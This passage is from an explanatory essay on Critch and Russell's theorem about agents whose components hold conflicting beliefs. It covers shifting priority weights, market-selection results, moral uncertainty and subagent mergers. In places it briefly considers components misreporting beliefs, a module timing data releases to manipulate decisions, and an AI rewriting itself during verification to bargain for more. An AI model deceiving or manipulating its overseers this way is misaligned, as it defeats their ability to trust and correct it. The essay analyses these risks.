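Desai and colleagues tested the behaviour in a modified version of FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west toward a goal. They gave the agent two components with opposed goals and different models of the ice. The first has goal 1 as its target and a model in which every move succeeds. The second has goal 2 as its target and a model in which each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent can always observe its position, so its only uncertainty is about which component's model is right, which it represents as a weight. The researchers computed a policy in advance with a standard planning method, then placed the agent in each kind of world.

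In the world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned toward goal 1. The theorem explains the turn. The first component gave each success a probability of 1 and the second gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied the first component's relative weight by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by 1.25⁸, or about six. When the agent turns also depends on the starting weights and on how far away the goals are.

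In the world where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first component had assigned this zero probability, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later outcome could restore the weight, since zero times any probability is zero. Unlike a wrong zero in a geometric pool, which affects every member, this one removes only the component with the error. If that component had given failure even a 1% chance, it would have kept a twentieth of its relative weight after the first failed move.

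The experiment illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it, since the proof already establishes how a Pareto-optimal agent behaves. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews, one referee wanted a partially observable environment, like the ones in the theory. Another pointed out that an agent with known models and a policy computed in advance is planning, despite the "reinforcement learning" in the title. The run does show that the shift can have an abrupt effect. The weights moved gradually for eight steps while the agent kept heading for the same goal, and then the second component lost nearly all of its expected utility.

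### What the theorem assumes

The policy must be able to use the agent's full memory, including any random choice it made at the start. In the cake example, once the robot has seen a red cake, Alice and Bob both know that it is red and no longer disagree. If the robot looked only at their current beliefs, it would have no reason to treat them differently. To carry out the bet, it has to remember that Alice thought red was likely and Bob didn't. In the grid world, keeping track of the agent's position and the current weight was enough.

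A much stronger assumption is that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, and still disagree after taking each other's views into account. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. If Alice suspects that Bob has already seen the cake through the baker's window, she should revise her own forecast instead of betting against his. By Aumann's theorem, Alice and Bob can disagree in this way only if they started from different probabilities.

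Critch told Filan that different starting points are normal, because people differ in their genes and culture. He was much less willing to accept that people have common knowledge of their disagreements. In his experience, when two people seem stuck, talking longer always reveals some confusion or difference in information. He meant this as a reason not to apply Aumann's theorem to real disputes, but his own theorem depends on the same common knowledge. If he is right about how people disagree, many of the bets in a real agreement would rest on misunderstandings that more conversation could have cleared up.

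One remedy would be to let the components trade. For example, Bob could get a larger starting weight in return for telling Alice what he has seen. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, calls this an open problem because nobody knows how to arrange such trades in practice.

The agent must also know the components' true beliefs, which they may have reasons to hide. The cake case suggests that a component can gain by misreporting. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob honestly reports 90% for green, while Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to be at 50%. If the cake is red, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in her favour, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 in Bob's favour, which is below 2, so they split it. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead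 of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get from always splitting. By hiding her confidence, Alice keeps her winnings when she is right and loses less when she is wrong. One of the NIPS referees had liked the theorem partly because a component seems to gain by supplying an accurate model, which would remove the temptation to cheat. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a workable scheme would have to solve.

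The theorem also takes the starting weights as given. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would never agree to it. If he can get 20 without an agreement, he will also turn down the policy at (29, 18), although it is Pareto optimal. Even well-chosen weights may not single out a policy he will accept. If Alice's weight is exactly 4.5 times Bob's, the policies at (29, 18) and (27, 27) and all mixtures of them tie, and only some of these give Bob at least 20. The second referee at NIPS doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement that wastes something to an efficient one that is unfair to them.

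Finally, the components must commit to the policy before the evidence arrives and not interfere with the agent afterwards. If the cake turns out to be green, Alice would rather split it. A split would then also be Pareto optimal, so the only reason to give Bob the whole cake is that Alice agreed to it when she expected red. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled, and they leave out cases in which the parties keep some control over the agent. That willingness is harder to count on over many observations, because a component that keeps predicting badly can lose almost all of its priority.

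## Where shifting weights lead, and whether components should accept them

How quickly a component loses priority depends on how much worse its predictions are than the others'. Each observation multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by a likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns these multiplications into a sum:

log(Alice's weight / Bob's weight) = log(w_A / w_B) + Σₜ log(P_A(oₜ) / P_B(oₜ)).

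Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights, and P_A(oₜ) is the probability Alice assigned to the observation at step t, given everything the agent had seen and done by then.

Suppose the starting weights are equal and the agent records each day whether it rains. It rains on 60% of days, and each day is independent of the others. Alice always puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Bob always puts it at 0.5. A rainy day multiplies Alice's relative weight by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each day by

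0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201.

The weights reach about 7.5 to 1 in Alice's favour if it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, and about 23,600 to 1 if it rains on 300 of the first 500.

Luck matters a good deal at first. Bob is ahead after 100 days if it has rained on 55 or fewer of them, and the chance of that is about 18%. After 500 days, his chance of being ahead is only about 1%.

The growth rate of 0.0201 is Bob's relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. If outcome s has true probability q(s) and forecast probability p(s), the relative entropy is Σₛ q(s) log(q(s) / p(s)), which is zero only for a perfect forecast. In general, the logarithm of the ratio grows at Bob's relative entropy minus Alice's. If Bob said 59% instead of 50%, he would still lose almost all his weight eventually, but about a hundred times more slowly.

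### Why both expect to gain

If it rains on half of all days, as Bob expects, the weights after 100 days will be about 7.7 to 1 in his favour. Alice and Bob also each expect to gain weight on the first day. Rain would raise Alice's share of the total weight from 50% to 54.5%, and a dry day would lower it to 44.4%. Calculated with their own probabilities, each one's expected share is 50.5%, so the two expected shares add up to 101%.

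A component that expects more weight doesn't always expect more utility. Jonas, for example, preferred the manager whose weights stayed fixed.

### When the weights don't concentrate

Weights do not concentrate on one component when the components are equally far from the truth, even if they disagree. Suppose it rains on half of all days, Alice says 60% and Bob says 40%. The logarithm of the ratio of their weights then has no drift, but it still wanders. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, studied traders in this position and found that neither loses for good, and that prices repeatedly come close to each trader's forecast without settling on a compromise.

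Components that learn from observations can also keep more of their weight. The table shows Alice's weight relative to Bob's for three versions of Bob, if it rains on exactly 60% of days.

| Days | Bob always says 50% | Bob starts out 90% sure of 50% and gives 60% a one-in-ten chance | Bob starts out treating every frequency as equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 23,600 | 10 | 18 |
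| 1,000 | 560 million | 10 | 26 |

The second Bob always gives the whole record of rain at least a tenth of the probability Alice gives it, so her weight relative to his can never exceed 10. The third Bob also learns the right frequency, but spreads his initial belief over so many possibilities that he keeps falling behind, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of days.

### Who survives in markets

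Economists had found the same arithmetic in financial markets while studying whether traders who predict badly eventually lose their money, leaving those who predict well to set prices. In the simplest model in *The Market Organism*, each trader divides an investment among the possible states in proportion to the probabilities the trader assigns them. The ratio between two traders' wealth is then multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as with the priority weights. The price of an asset that pays 1 in some state is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities for that state. Blume and Easley conclude that such a market is a Bayesian learner.

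The connection holds for other kinds of trader too. In a Pareto-optimal division of goods, an extra unit must add the same amount to the social total whoever gets it. That amount is the product of the trader's starting weight, the probability the trader gave to events so far, the trader's marginal utility, and a factor for impatience. The product of the first two is Critch's priority weight. If the traders are equally patient and their utility is the logarithm of consumption, their consumption is proportional to their priority weights. After 500 days, Alice would consume 23,600 times as much as the stubborn Bob.

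Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that traders who predict inaccurately lose out to those who predict accurately if all have the same discount factor, the number by which a trader multiplies utility that arrives one period later. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, lists the other conditions. Traders must be able to insure against every state, their incomes must stay within fixed limits, they must maximise subjective expected utility, and at least one of them must eventually predict accurately. Their attitudes to risk make no difference. To count as accurate, a trader's probabilities for the entire future must approach the true ones. The third Bob learns how often it rains but doesn't meet this standard, because he always gives zero probability to the long-run frequency being exactly 60%.

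Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation and found that survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors. Their later draft combines the two in a survival index, the logarithm of the discount factor minus the relative entropy, so patience can make up for poor forecasts. If Alice's discount factor is 0.95 and the stubborn Bob's is 0.97, Bob ends up with everything even though Alice's forecasts are perfect. The result can fail if traders can't insure against every state. For example, an overly optimistic trader may save too much and come to dominate.

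*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets where people bet on whether an event will happen. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises its expected long-run growth rate. If Alice and Bob are Kelly bettors with equal wealth, the market price of rain is 55%. After a rainy day Alice holds 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55 = 54.5% of the money, the same share as calculated earlier. The paper assumes that bettors learn nothing from the price and ignore their own effect on it. Under those conditions it also proves that the market's forecasts are nearly as good as those of the best bettor. If the penalty for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the market's total penalty exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. For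 Alice this limit is 0.69, regardless of the weather or how long the betting lasts.

But a market of this kind can also lose useful information. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one trader puts the chance of rain at 40% while another puts it at 65%. If they start with equal wealth, the market's estimate would begin at 52.5% and end up at 40%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because they select the most accurate trader and so lose the benefit of balancing opposite errors.

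*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. Regret here is the shortfall in log wealth compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Algorithms whose average regret falls to zero can therefore still lose everything to a Bayesian who considers a finite list of models that includes the true one. But if every model on the list is slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses everything to those same algorithms.

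A change in the world can also leave the weights badly out of date. Suppose that after the 500 days the frequency of rain drops to 50%, so the stubborn Bob is right from then on. His weight would take about another 490 days to catch up with Alice's. Easley and colleagues propose a modified update that never lets a model's weight become negligible, so it can recover faster.

### What the bet on the cake is worth

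The robot's bet on the colour of the cake yields a total of 30 whichever colour comes up, while an equal split yields 40. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because their differing beliefs lead them to expect 54 between them, so their unanimity is spurious. The bet also fails the no-betting test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, because no single probability of red would make it better than an equal split for both of them. Alice's share requires a probability above ⅔, and Bob's requires one below ⅓.

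Even if Alice is right about the colour, there is a better policy than the bet. If red has a probability of 0.9, the bet gives Alice a true expectation of 27, which is 7 more than a split would, and gives Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and split it with probability 0.3. Alice would still expect 27, and Bob's true expectation would rise to 6. Bob would reject this policy beforehand because he believes that the bet is worth 27 to him.

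Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, prove a general version for economies in which people trade claims on future consumption. If two people disagree about the probability of some course of events, no ex ante Pareto-optimal allocation that gives something to both is Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. The optimal division under a single set of probabilities depends only on how much there is to divide, but when beliefs conflict it also depends on who predicted events better. The paper also shows that when discount factors are equal, no one's consumption dwindles to nothing under an allocation that is optimal by the true probabilities.

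In the paper, Blume and Easley, who did much of the work on market survival, and their coauthors reject ex ante Pareto as a standard of welfare when beliefs differ. In one simulation, two states are equally likely, but one kind of trader puts the first at 55%. That trader's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, and the welfare loss equals a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption. For beliefs between 45% and 55%, the worst-off trader's utility can fall to −2.139 when people can bet on everything, but never below −2.011 when they can trade only a risk-free bond. With correct beliefs and full insurance, it would be −2. These figures come from a small model with chosen parameters, and Blume and colleagues admit that they know of no compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ. In another example, an equal split is better for both people only if the true probability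 lies between about 45% and 55%.

Ex ante Pareto optimality may still be useful for reaching agreement. Suppose Bob could get an outcome he values at 22 by owning a separate robot. He would refuse to share a robot that always splits the cake, but he would share one that bets. If separate robots would lead to a wasteful contest, as Critch feared with nations, it might be reasonable to accept a guaranteed loss of 10 to avoid it. But this argument depends on Bob being able to walk away, so a planner who already controls the cake has no reason to arrange the bet.

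### Should the better predictor's values count for more?

A component can be excellent at forecasting rain and want something terrible, yet its priority weight grows with every success.

The usual answer is that the extra weight comes from a bet and has nothing to do with merit. Bob accepted less influence if it rained often in return for more if it didn't. This answer is fair if Bob knew what he was agreeing to, but less convincing if someone else chose the policy and assigned Bob his part in the bet.

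The shift would have a different justification if the fictional coin Critch describes were real, because predicting well would then be evidence of having the correct utility function. But he notes that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way often counts as a type error. Facts can bear on what someone wants in ordinary cases too. For example, Alice may support a dam only because she thinks it will prevent floods. New evidence about floods already changes her expected utility from the dam, so raising the weight on all her other wishes would need a separate justification.

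The bets can also be read as something the members do for the common good. A selfish bettor would care mainly about tipping points. Once Alice has more than twice Bob's weight, for example, she gets the whole cake, so raising the ratio from 3:1 to 4:1 gains her nothing. Yet the weights follow the same simple formula near a tipping point and far from one. Jonas also loses 1.5 by his own estimate when the manager's weights shift, but Mara gains 6. The sum of their expectations, weighted 1 and 2, rises from 23 to 26, so Jonas could accept the shift for the partnership's sake.

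The cake example doesn't need this reading. If half a cake were worth more than 20, the robot would still bet at any value below 27, and Alice and Bob would each prefer the bet for selfish reasons up to that same value. In the field example, it is doubtful that shifting the weights serves the common good. The shift lowers the weighted total from 20 to 16 in a wet season and changes nothing in a dry one, so Jonas's sacrifice would never raise the total. The gain of 3 exists only when each owner's expectation is calculated with different odds.

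### Reasons to leave

A component that has lost its bets may want to stop cooperating. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward a losing component could still expect in their grid world. At each point along the robot's path, they averaged the reward from 100 simulations of the rest of the journey, run in the world as that component believed it to be. When moves always succeeded, the second component's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, then dropped sharply as the robot turned toward the other goal. When the first move failed, the first component could tell at once that the robot would never reach that component's goal. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". They measured only the expected reward from staying, on two paths, so their results don't show how strong the temptation would be.

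In a longer series of bets, a losing component that doesn't learn may be content to stay. After 100 days, with the weights at 7.5 to 1 against him, the Bob who always says 50% expects the weights to be even again in about another 100 days. The losing trader in the simulation by Blume and colleagues also blames bad luck for the decline and expects to own nearly everything in the end. A component that learns has more reason to leave, because it can see that it won't regain its weight.

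The standard remedy is a binding commitment. Bob has good reason to want one beforehand, since without it Alice would never let him have the cake if it turned out green. He also has a reason to keep it afterwards, the same one the mother has for honouring her coin toss, because by his own estimate he had a real chance of getting the cake. But Critch and Russell are considering parties as powerful as nations, and it is hard to see who would hold a nation to a bet it had lost.

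One could instead limit the losses. In the simulated markets, a borrowing limit caps how much wealth a trader can lose, while a tax on trades only slows the loss. A cap on the ratio of priority weights would work like the borrowing limit, but it would sacrifice some ex ante Pareto optimality. The cap would also have to be tight. Alice gets Bob's half of the cake as soon as her weight is more than twice his, so he would still lose it under a limit of 10 to 1.

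*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests treating the weights as a currency. In its main example, Alice and Bob bargain over 100 tokens that are worth a cent each to her and $10 million each to him. If they can divide only the tokens, standard bargaining rules give them 50 each. Both do better if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice out of the proceeds, which requires a binding agreement. Where no money is available, components could compensate each other with weight, and the post interprets Critch's result as a series of bets with weight as the stakes. This explains how components could strike a deal at the start, when Bob might ask for a larger weight in return for taking more risk. It doesn't help much with desertion, because a component that has lost nearly all its weight has nothing to give or receive that would keep it in the agreement, so money held outside the agent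 would work better.

### Reasons to lie

Alice gained in the cake example by claiming to be 50% sure of red when she was 90% sure. According to Critch, a component may also be tempted to overstate what it could get without an agreement, so that the others offer it a larger starting weight. Or it may be tempted to distort its beliefs to make the agent's decisions seem more important to it than they are.

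Easley and colleagues show that a market trader who wants the fastest expected growth, and who is too small to affect prices, should bet exactly according to their beliefs. For the same reason, honest reports would be best for many small components that each maximised the expected logarithm of their weight. With two large components, an honest report may not be best. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her share after one day, her best report is about 57% rain, although she believes 60%. As with the cake, she gains by moving her report toward Bob's.

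Critch hopes that the economic theory of honest reporting can help, and cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite among others. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's best-known result, proved in 1983, is that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation of an item private, and it is uncertain which of them values it more, no voluntary scheme without outside money can both make honesty worthwhile and ensure that every beneficial trade happens. Components with private beliefs may face a similar choice between honest reports and full Pareto optimality.

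## What the limits imply for an agent with several values

The results about conflicting beliefs don't apply to every agent with several values. A person who loves music and also wants to save money has two values but only one view of how likely it is to rain, so the results don't apply to them. They do apply to a company whose sales and research departments make separate forecasts, because it has two sets of beliefs as well as two sets of aims.

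### Several values, one set of beliefs

When an agent judges all its values by the same probabilities, it can add the values together before or after averaging over outcomes and get the same result. Mongin's impossibility theorem doesn't apply, an option can't look better on every value because of conflicting forecasts, and priority weights don't shift. The agent can satisfy ex ante Pareto and still maximise the expectation of one utility function with fixed weights.

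A single utility function can contain several values. Suppose someone has ten free hours a week for music and friends. Each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, and music counts double. The best split is eight hours of music and two with friends, which scores 2√8 + √2 ≈ 7.1. Ten hours of music scores 6.3. If the friends go away for a month, the person will spend more time on music, but the weights stay the same.

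The compromise here comes from diminishing returns. If every hour were worth as much as the one before, the person would spend all ten on music and none with friends. Ethicists who study uncertainty now debate whether that is a fault in the weighted sum.

### Moral theories inside one person

When a person is unsure which moral theory is right, the theories they take seriously can be treated as components. MacAskill and Ord defend a weighted sum for this case in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. An option's choice-worthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, and the person weights each theory by their confidence in it. The theories all use the person's own probabilities for ordinary facts. A wet summer is no evidence for or against utilitarianism, so it doesn't change the weights.

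Some doctrines also make factual claims. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who has almost no faith in a religion but accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the religion also predicts that prayer cures the sick, and prayer doesn't, the donor should give the religion less weight. Unlike the shift in Critch's agent, this change in weight reflects learning, because the donor is uncertain whether the religion is true. The case also shows a weakness of weighted sums, since a tiny weight on an enormous value can still determine the choice.

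Kaczmarek and his coauthors object mainly to how a weighted sum divides money. In their main example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She is 60% confident in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth 5 and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 1, and 40% confident in a theory on which these values are reversed. Deworming has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per dollar and soup kitchens have 2.6, so under a weighted sum everything goes to deworming. Kaczmarek and his coauthors think she should split the money 60 to 40 between deworming and soup kitchens, because each theory should get a share in proportion to her confidence in it. Imaginary representatives of the theories can also make deals.

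The deals matter when the theories' representatives would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If one representative spends half of Jane's budget on fertility treatment and the other spends half on contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 under each theory. Spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 under each theory, so the representatives agree to buy nets. But maximizing an equal-weighted sum also selects the nets, without any bargaining, because they have the highest total. This case therefore gives Jane no reason to prefer the proportional approach.

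Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, studied another way to combine theories, the Nash bargaining solution, which also tends to favour compromise. It can recommend splitting a budget between poverty relief and animal welfare, but it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one of them just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the toss. These people seem to care how the money ends up divided, as ex post egalitarians do, while the rule depends only on the expected value under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that either extra money does less and less good in such cases, so that a weighted sum would split it too, or splitting is not better after all.

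They also found that compromise can depend on how one groups decisions. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people nearby. She gives equal credence to two theories, which value her options like this:

| Jenny's choices | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
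| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the theories conflict on each one, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 on each theory. If she takes them together, the Nash solution is the second row, which is worth 9 on each theory. An equal-weighted sum selects the second row either way. That consistency is an advantage of the sum, because nobody can plan all the choices of a lifetime at once.

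The weighted sum needs a common scale for the theories, and Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that one always exists. A theory that only forbids and permits is hard to compare with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. MacAskill and Ord recommend their rule only when it can be applied. Where no common scale exists, Jane has to find another method, and this need seems a better argument for compromise than the idea that a theory deserves its share.

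### Components with beliefs of their own

An agent whose components hold conflicting beliefs has a harder choice. It can keep ex ante Pareto by letting priority weights shift, as Critch's agent does, but it then doesn't rank outcomes by one utility function with fixed weights. Or it can use fixed weights and one set of probabilities, but it will sometimes overrule its components when they all agree. In Dietrich's version of the duel, both gentlemen want to fight before the news arrives, but the linear and geometric pools both reject the duel.

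Pooling therefore doesn't remove the conflict as long as the components keep their own beliefs. If they all adopt the pooled belief, they share the same beliefs, and ex ante Pareto no longer creates the conflict.

Subagents that learn separately can sometimes make this change. Suppose a delivery company trains one software module to save time and another to save fuel. The first has records of 20 mornings on a bridge, with traffic jams on 18. The second has records of 20 other mornings, with jams on 2. Their estimates of the chance of a jam are 90% and 10%, as far apart as Alice and Bob on the colour of the cake. But the combined records show jams on 20 of the 40 mornings. If the mornings were otherwise comparable, the company should give both modules all the records instead of letting them bet their priority on the traffic.

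If the modules still disagree after seeing the same records, the company has to choose a pool or let the weights shift. This choice matters more when information arrives in stages. Dietrich notes that if a group's new preferences don't follow from its old ones by Bayes' rule, someone may be able to manipulate its decisions by delaying information. A module that controls when the others see its data would be well placed to do this.

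A person's past selves can't look at new records. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses past selves in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves. He imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who then learns that souls don't exist. If this person kept judging the goal by the old beliefs, they would have to act on increasingly convoluted suppositions in which God exists after all. Ngo thinks it more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture while alive.

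Critch's rule would also reduce the goal's influence, because the old beliefs predicted later events badly. But if the younger self counted as one component, the rule would reduce the influence of all its other wishes too, even those unrelated to heaven. Someone who only wants to correct an old mistake would do better to judge each wish by current beliefs.

### Can an agent be unfair to one of its values?

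A weighted sum can still seem unfair when everyone has the same beliefs, as Diamond's example and the choice between m and m′ showed. These objections are less convincing when the components belong to one agent. In Diamond's example, B is a separate person who goes without the good. If A and B are instead one person's love of music and love of football, the person who misses the match also enjoys the concert.

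The conflict between equality and unanimous expectations also becomes easier to avoid. If A and B are people, a planner who takes the square roots of their utilities overrides their attitudes to risk. But an agent has to set the scale for its own love of music, and it could use the square roots as the utilities from the start. Prospect m then has an expected utility of (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 on each value, and m′ has (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5, so m′ is better on each value and on their sum. Someone who wants a balanced life can therefore have one and keep both the weighted sum and ex ante Pareto.

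A preference for fair chances is harder to build in. Scott Garrabrant, whose arguments Ngo found persuasive, rejects the independence axiom because he thinks fairness can depend on what might have happened. In his example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like best. They plan to move there if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan as a whole already favors Bob. Under the independence axiom, the chance of California should not affect how they rank Atlanta against Boston.

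Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat their own preferences in the same way, but that is a much larger step. If the job falls through, the plan compensates Alice for the risk she took. Someone deciding alone would move to the city they like less, and there would be nobody to compensate.

The case for fairness is stronger if the components can obstruct the agent. Someone who always puts work ahead of rest may end up too tired to work. This is a good reason to rest, but a weighted sum can already account for the lost work. As with the longboat, a concern about consequences can look like a concern about fairness.

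If an agent's components can leave, the agent has a reason to bargain, and Ngo gives the American states as an example. If the components represent people, those people may have claims of their own. If Jane were managing a fund to which two donors had contributed 60% and 40%, it would be natural to let each donor direct their own share. In the original case, the money is Jane's, and neither moral theory contributed any of it.

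Even where an internal agreement would help, it isn't obvious what would make it binding. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo concedes that later versions of an agent may be under great pressure to break commitments that earlier versions made by mistake. He suggests that the agent could still have reason to keep them, because if it ignores its past selves, it can hardly expect loyalty from its future ones. If the agent has become richer and more capable, keeping old promises may also take few of its resources. He describes these ideas as speculative. They don't by themselves give an adult a moral reason to fulfill a childhood wish.

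### Do subagents merge into one maximiser?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once thought that a committee of subagents was a natural alternative to a single utility maximiser. His essay *Why Subagents?* argues that a committee that acts only by unanimous agreement can lack a preference between some options without being exploitable, and compares a market to such a committee. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members would do better to sign a contract that fills in the missing preferences.

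In their example, Wentworth has to share a pizza with a friend, David. Strangers occasionally offer to exchange it for one with another topping, and either Wentworth or David can veto the exchange.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore end up keeping mushroom, even though trading it for anchovy and then for pepperoni would leave both better off.

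The contract is a lottery. With some probability, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. If this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members who can make such contracts will keep making them until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

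The argument assumes that both members expect the same offers. Each move to anchovy costs John 1 and gains David 2, while each move on to pepperoni gains John 2 and costs David 1. Suppose John thinks that without vetoes, moves to anchovy would happen three times as often as moves on to pepperoni, and David thinks the reverse. If they gave up their vetoes with the same small probability, each would expect to lose 3 for every 2 he gained. Using different probabilities wouldn't help, because John would want David to give up his veto at least one and a half times as often as John gives up his own, and David would agree to at most two-thirds as often.

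*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this problem and suggests that bets or insurance might solve it. Bets could produce an agreement, but, as in the cake example, that agreement can rely on incompatible forecasts. Bets would also lead the group toward shifting weights instead of fixed ones.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the conclusion even for an agent with one set of beliefs. He proves that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid plans that are worse by its own preferences, provided it looks ahead. At each step, it considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks one that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier step. An agent that starts with mushroom and foresees an offer of anchovy followed by one of pepperoni won't plan to keep the mushroom, since it could have pepperoni instead. It will accept the anchovy, planning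 either to keep it or to exchange it for pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell could reply that following such a plan amounts to acquiring the missing preference. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He also proves that the agent's choices never become more complete if no new options appear, and that there is a permanent limit on how complete they can become if new options do appear.

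The two arguments concern different agents. In the pizza example, the members judge each exchange without considering later ones, so a contract made in advance can help them. Petersen's strongest results are for agents that plan ahead, and they show that an agent with shared beliefs can use fixed weights but doesn't have to. Harsanyi's theorem requires the whole agent to have complete preferences, but an agent that is unsure how music compares with friendship might reasonably leave some trade-offs open.

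In 2025 Ngo argued that a weighted sum is too inflexible when separate agents join into one. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The new agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. A coin toss would be fairer, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost would want to back out.

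One critic replied that people with such preferences have no reason to fear an all-or-nothing outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob have £90 to spend on cakes. A cake costs £9 for one of them and £10 for the other, and each is equally likely to get the lower price. If they always divide the money equally, each expects 4.75 cakes. An agent that gives them equal weight would spend everything on whoever has the lower price, so each would expect 5 cakes. Both should prefer that agent, even though one of them will get nothing.

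Ngo accepted the reasoning but thought it relied on ideal conditions. Without them, Alice and Bob would each have a reason to misstate how hard they are to supply with cake. Whichever of them learned they would get nothing would have a reason to defect. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's money toward feeding her.

Another critic argued that two AIs should at least choose a Pareto optimal merger, and that such mergers produce an agent that maximises a weighted sum, sometimes after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo compared this to a marriage. To make all of a couple's decisions consistent, one spouse might have to control everything, and the other would be unwise to trust them that far. Couples and democracies accept some waste so that nobody has that much power.

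The critics also discussed how an AI could prove what it wants. One proposed that both sides watch it being rebuilt from known code. Ngo answered that an AI could use the rebuilding to become an AI that really would be furious without cake, and so bargain for more.

In a third exchange, a critic described an agent whose utility is the square of its money, so it prefers an even chance of $2 or nothing to a certain $1. But the agent would prefer a certain $2 to that lottery, so it doesn't prefer the lottery to both of its possible results. The example therefore doesn't refute Ngo's point about coin tosses.

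Ngo suggests that the components agree on a procedure that each has reason to follow honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For larger agents, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. He reads Critch's theorem as a sign that bargaining tends to lead to something like a market. These proposals address problems that arise among companies, countries and AIs that can lie to each other or leave. They seem less useful for combining one person's taste for music and wish to save money, since neither can misreport private information or leave.

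### Three designs for the cake

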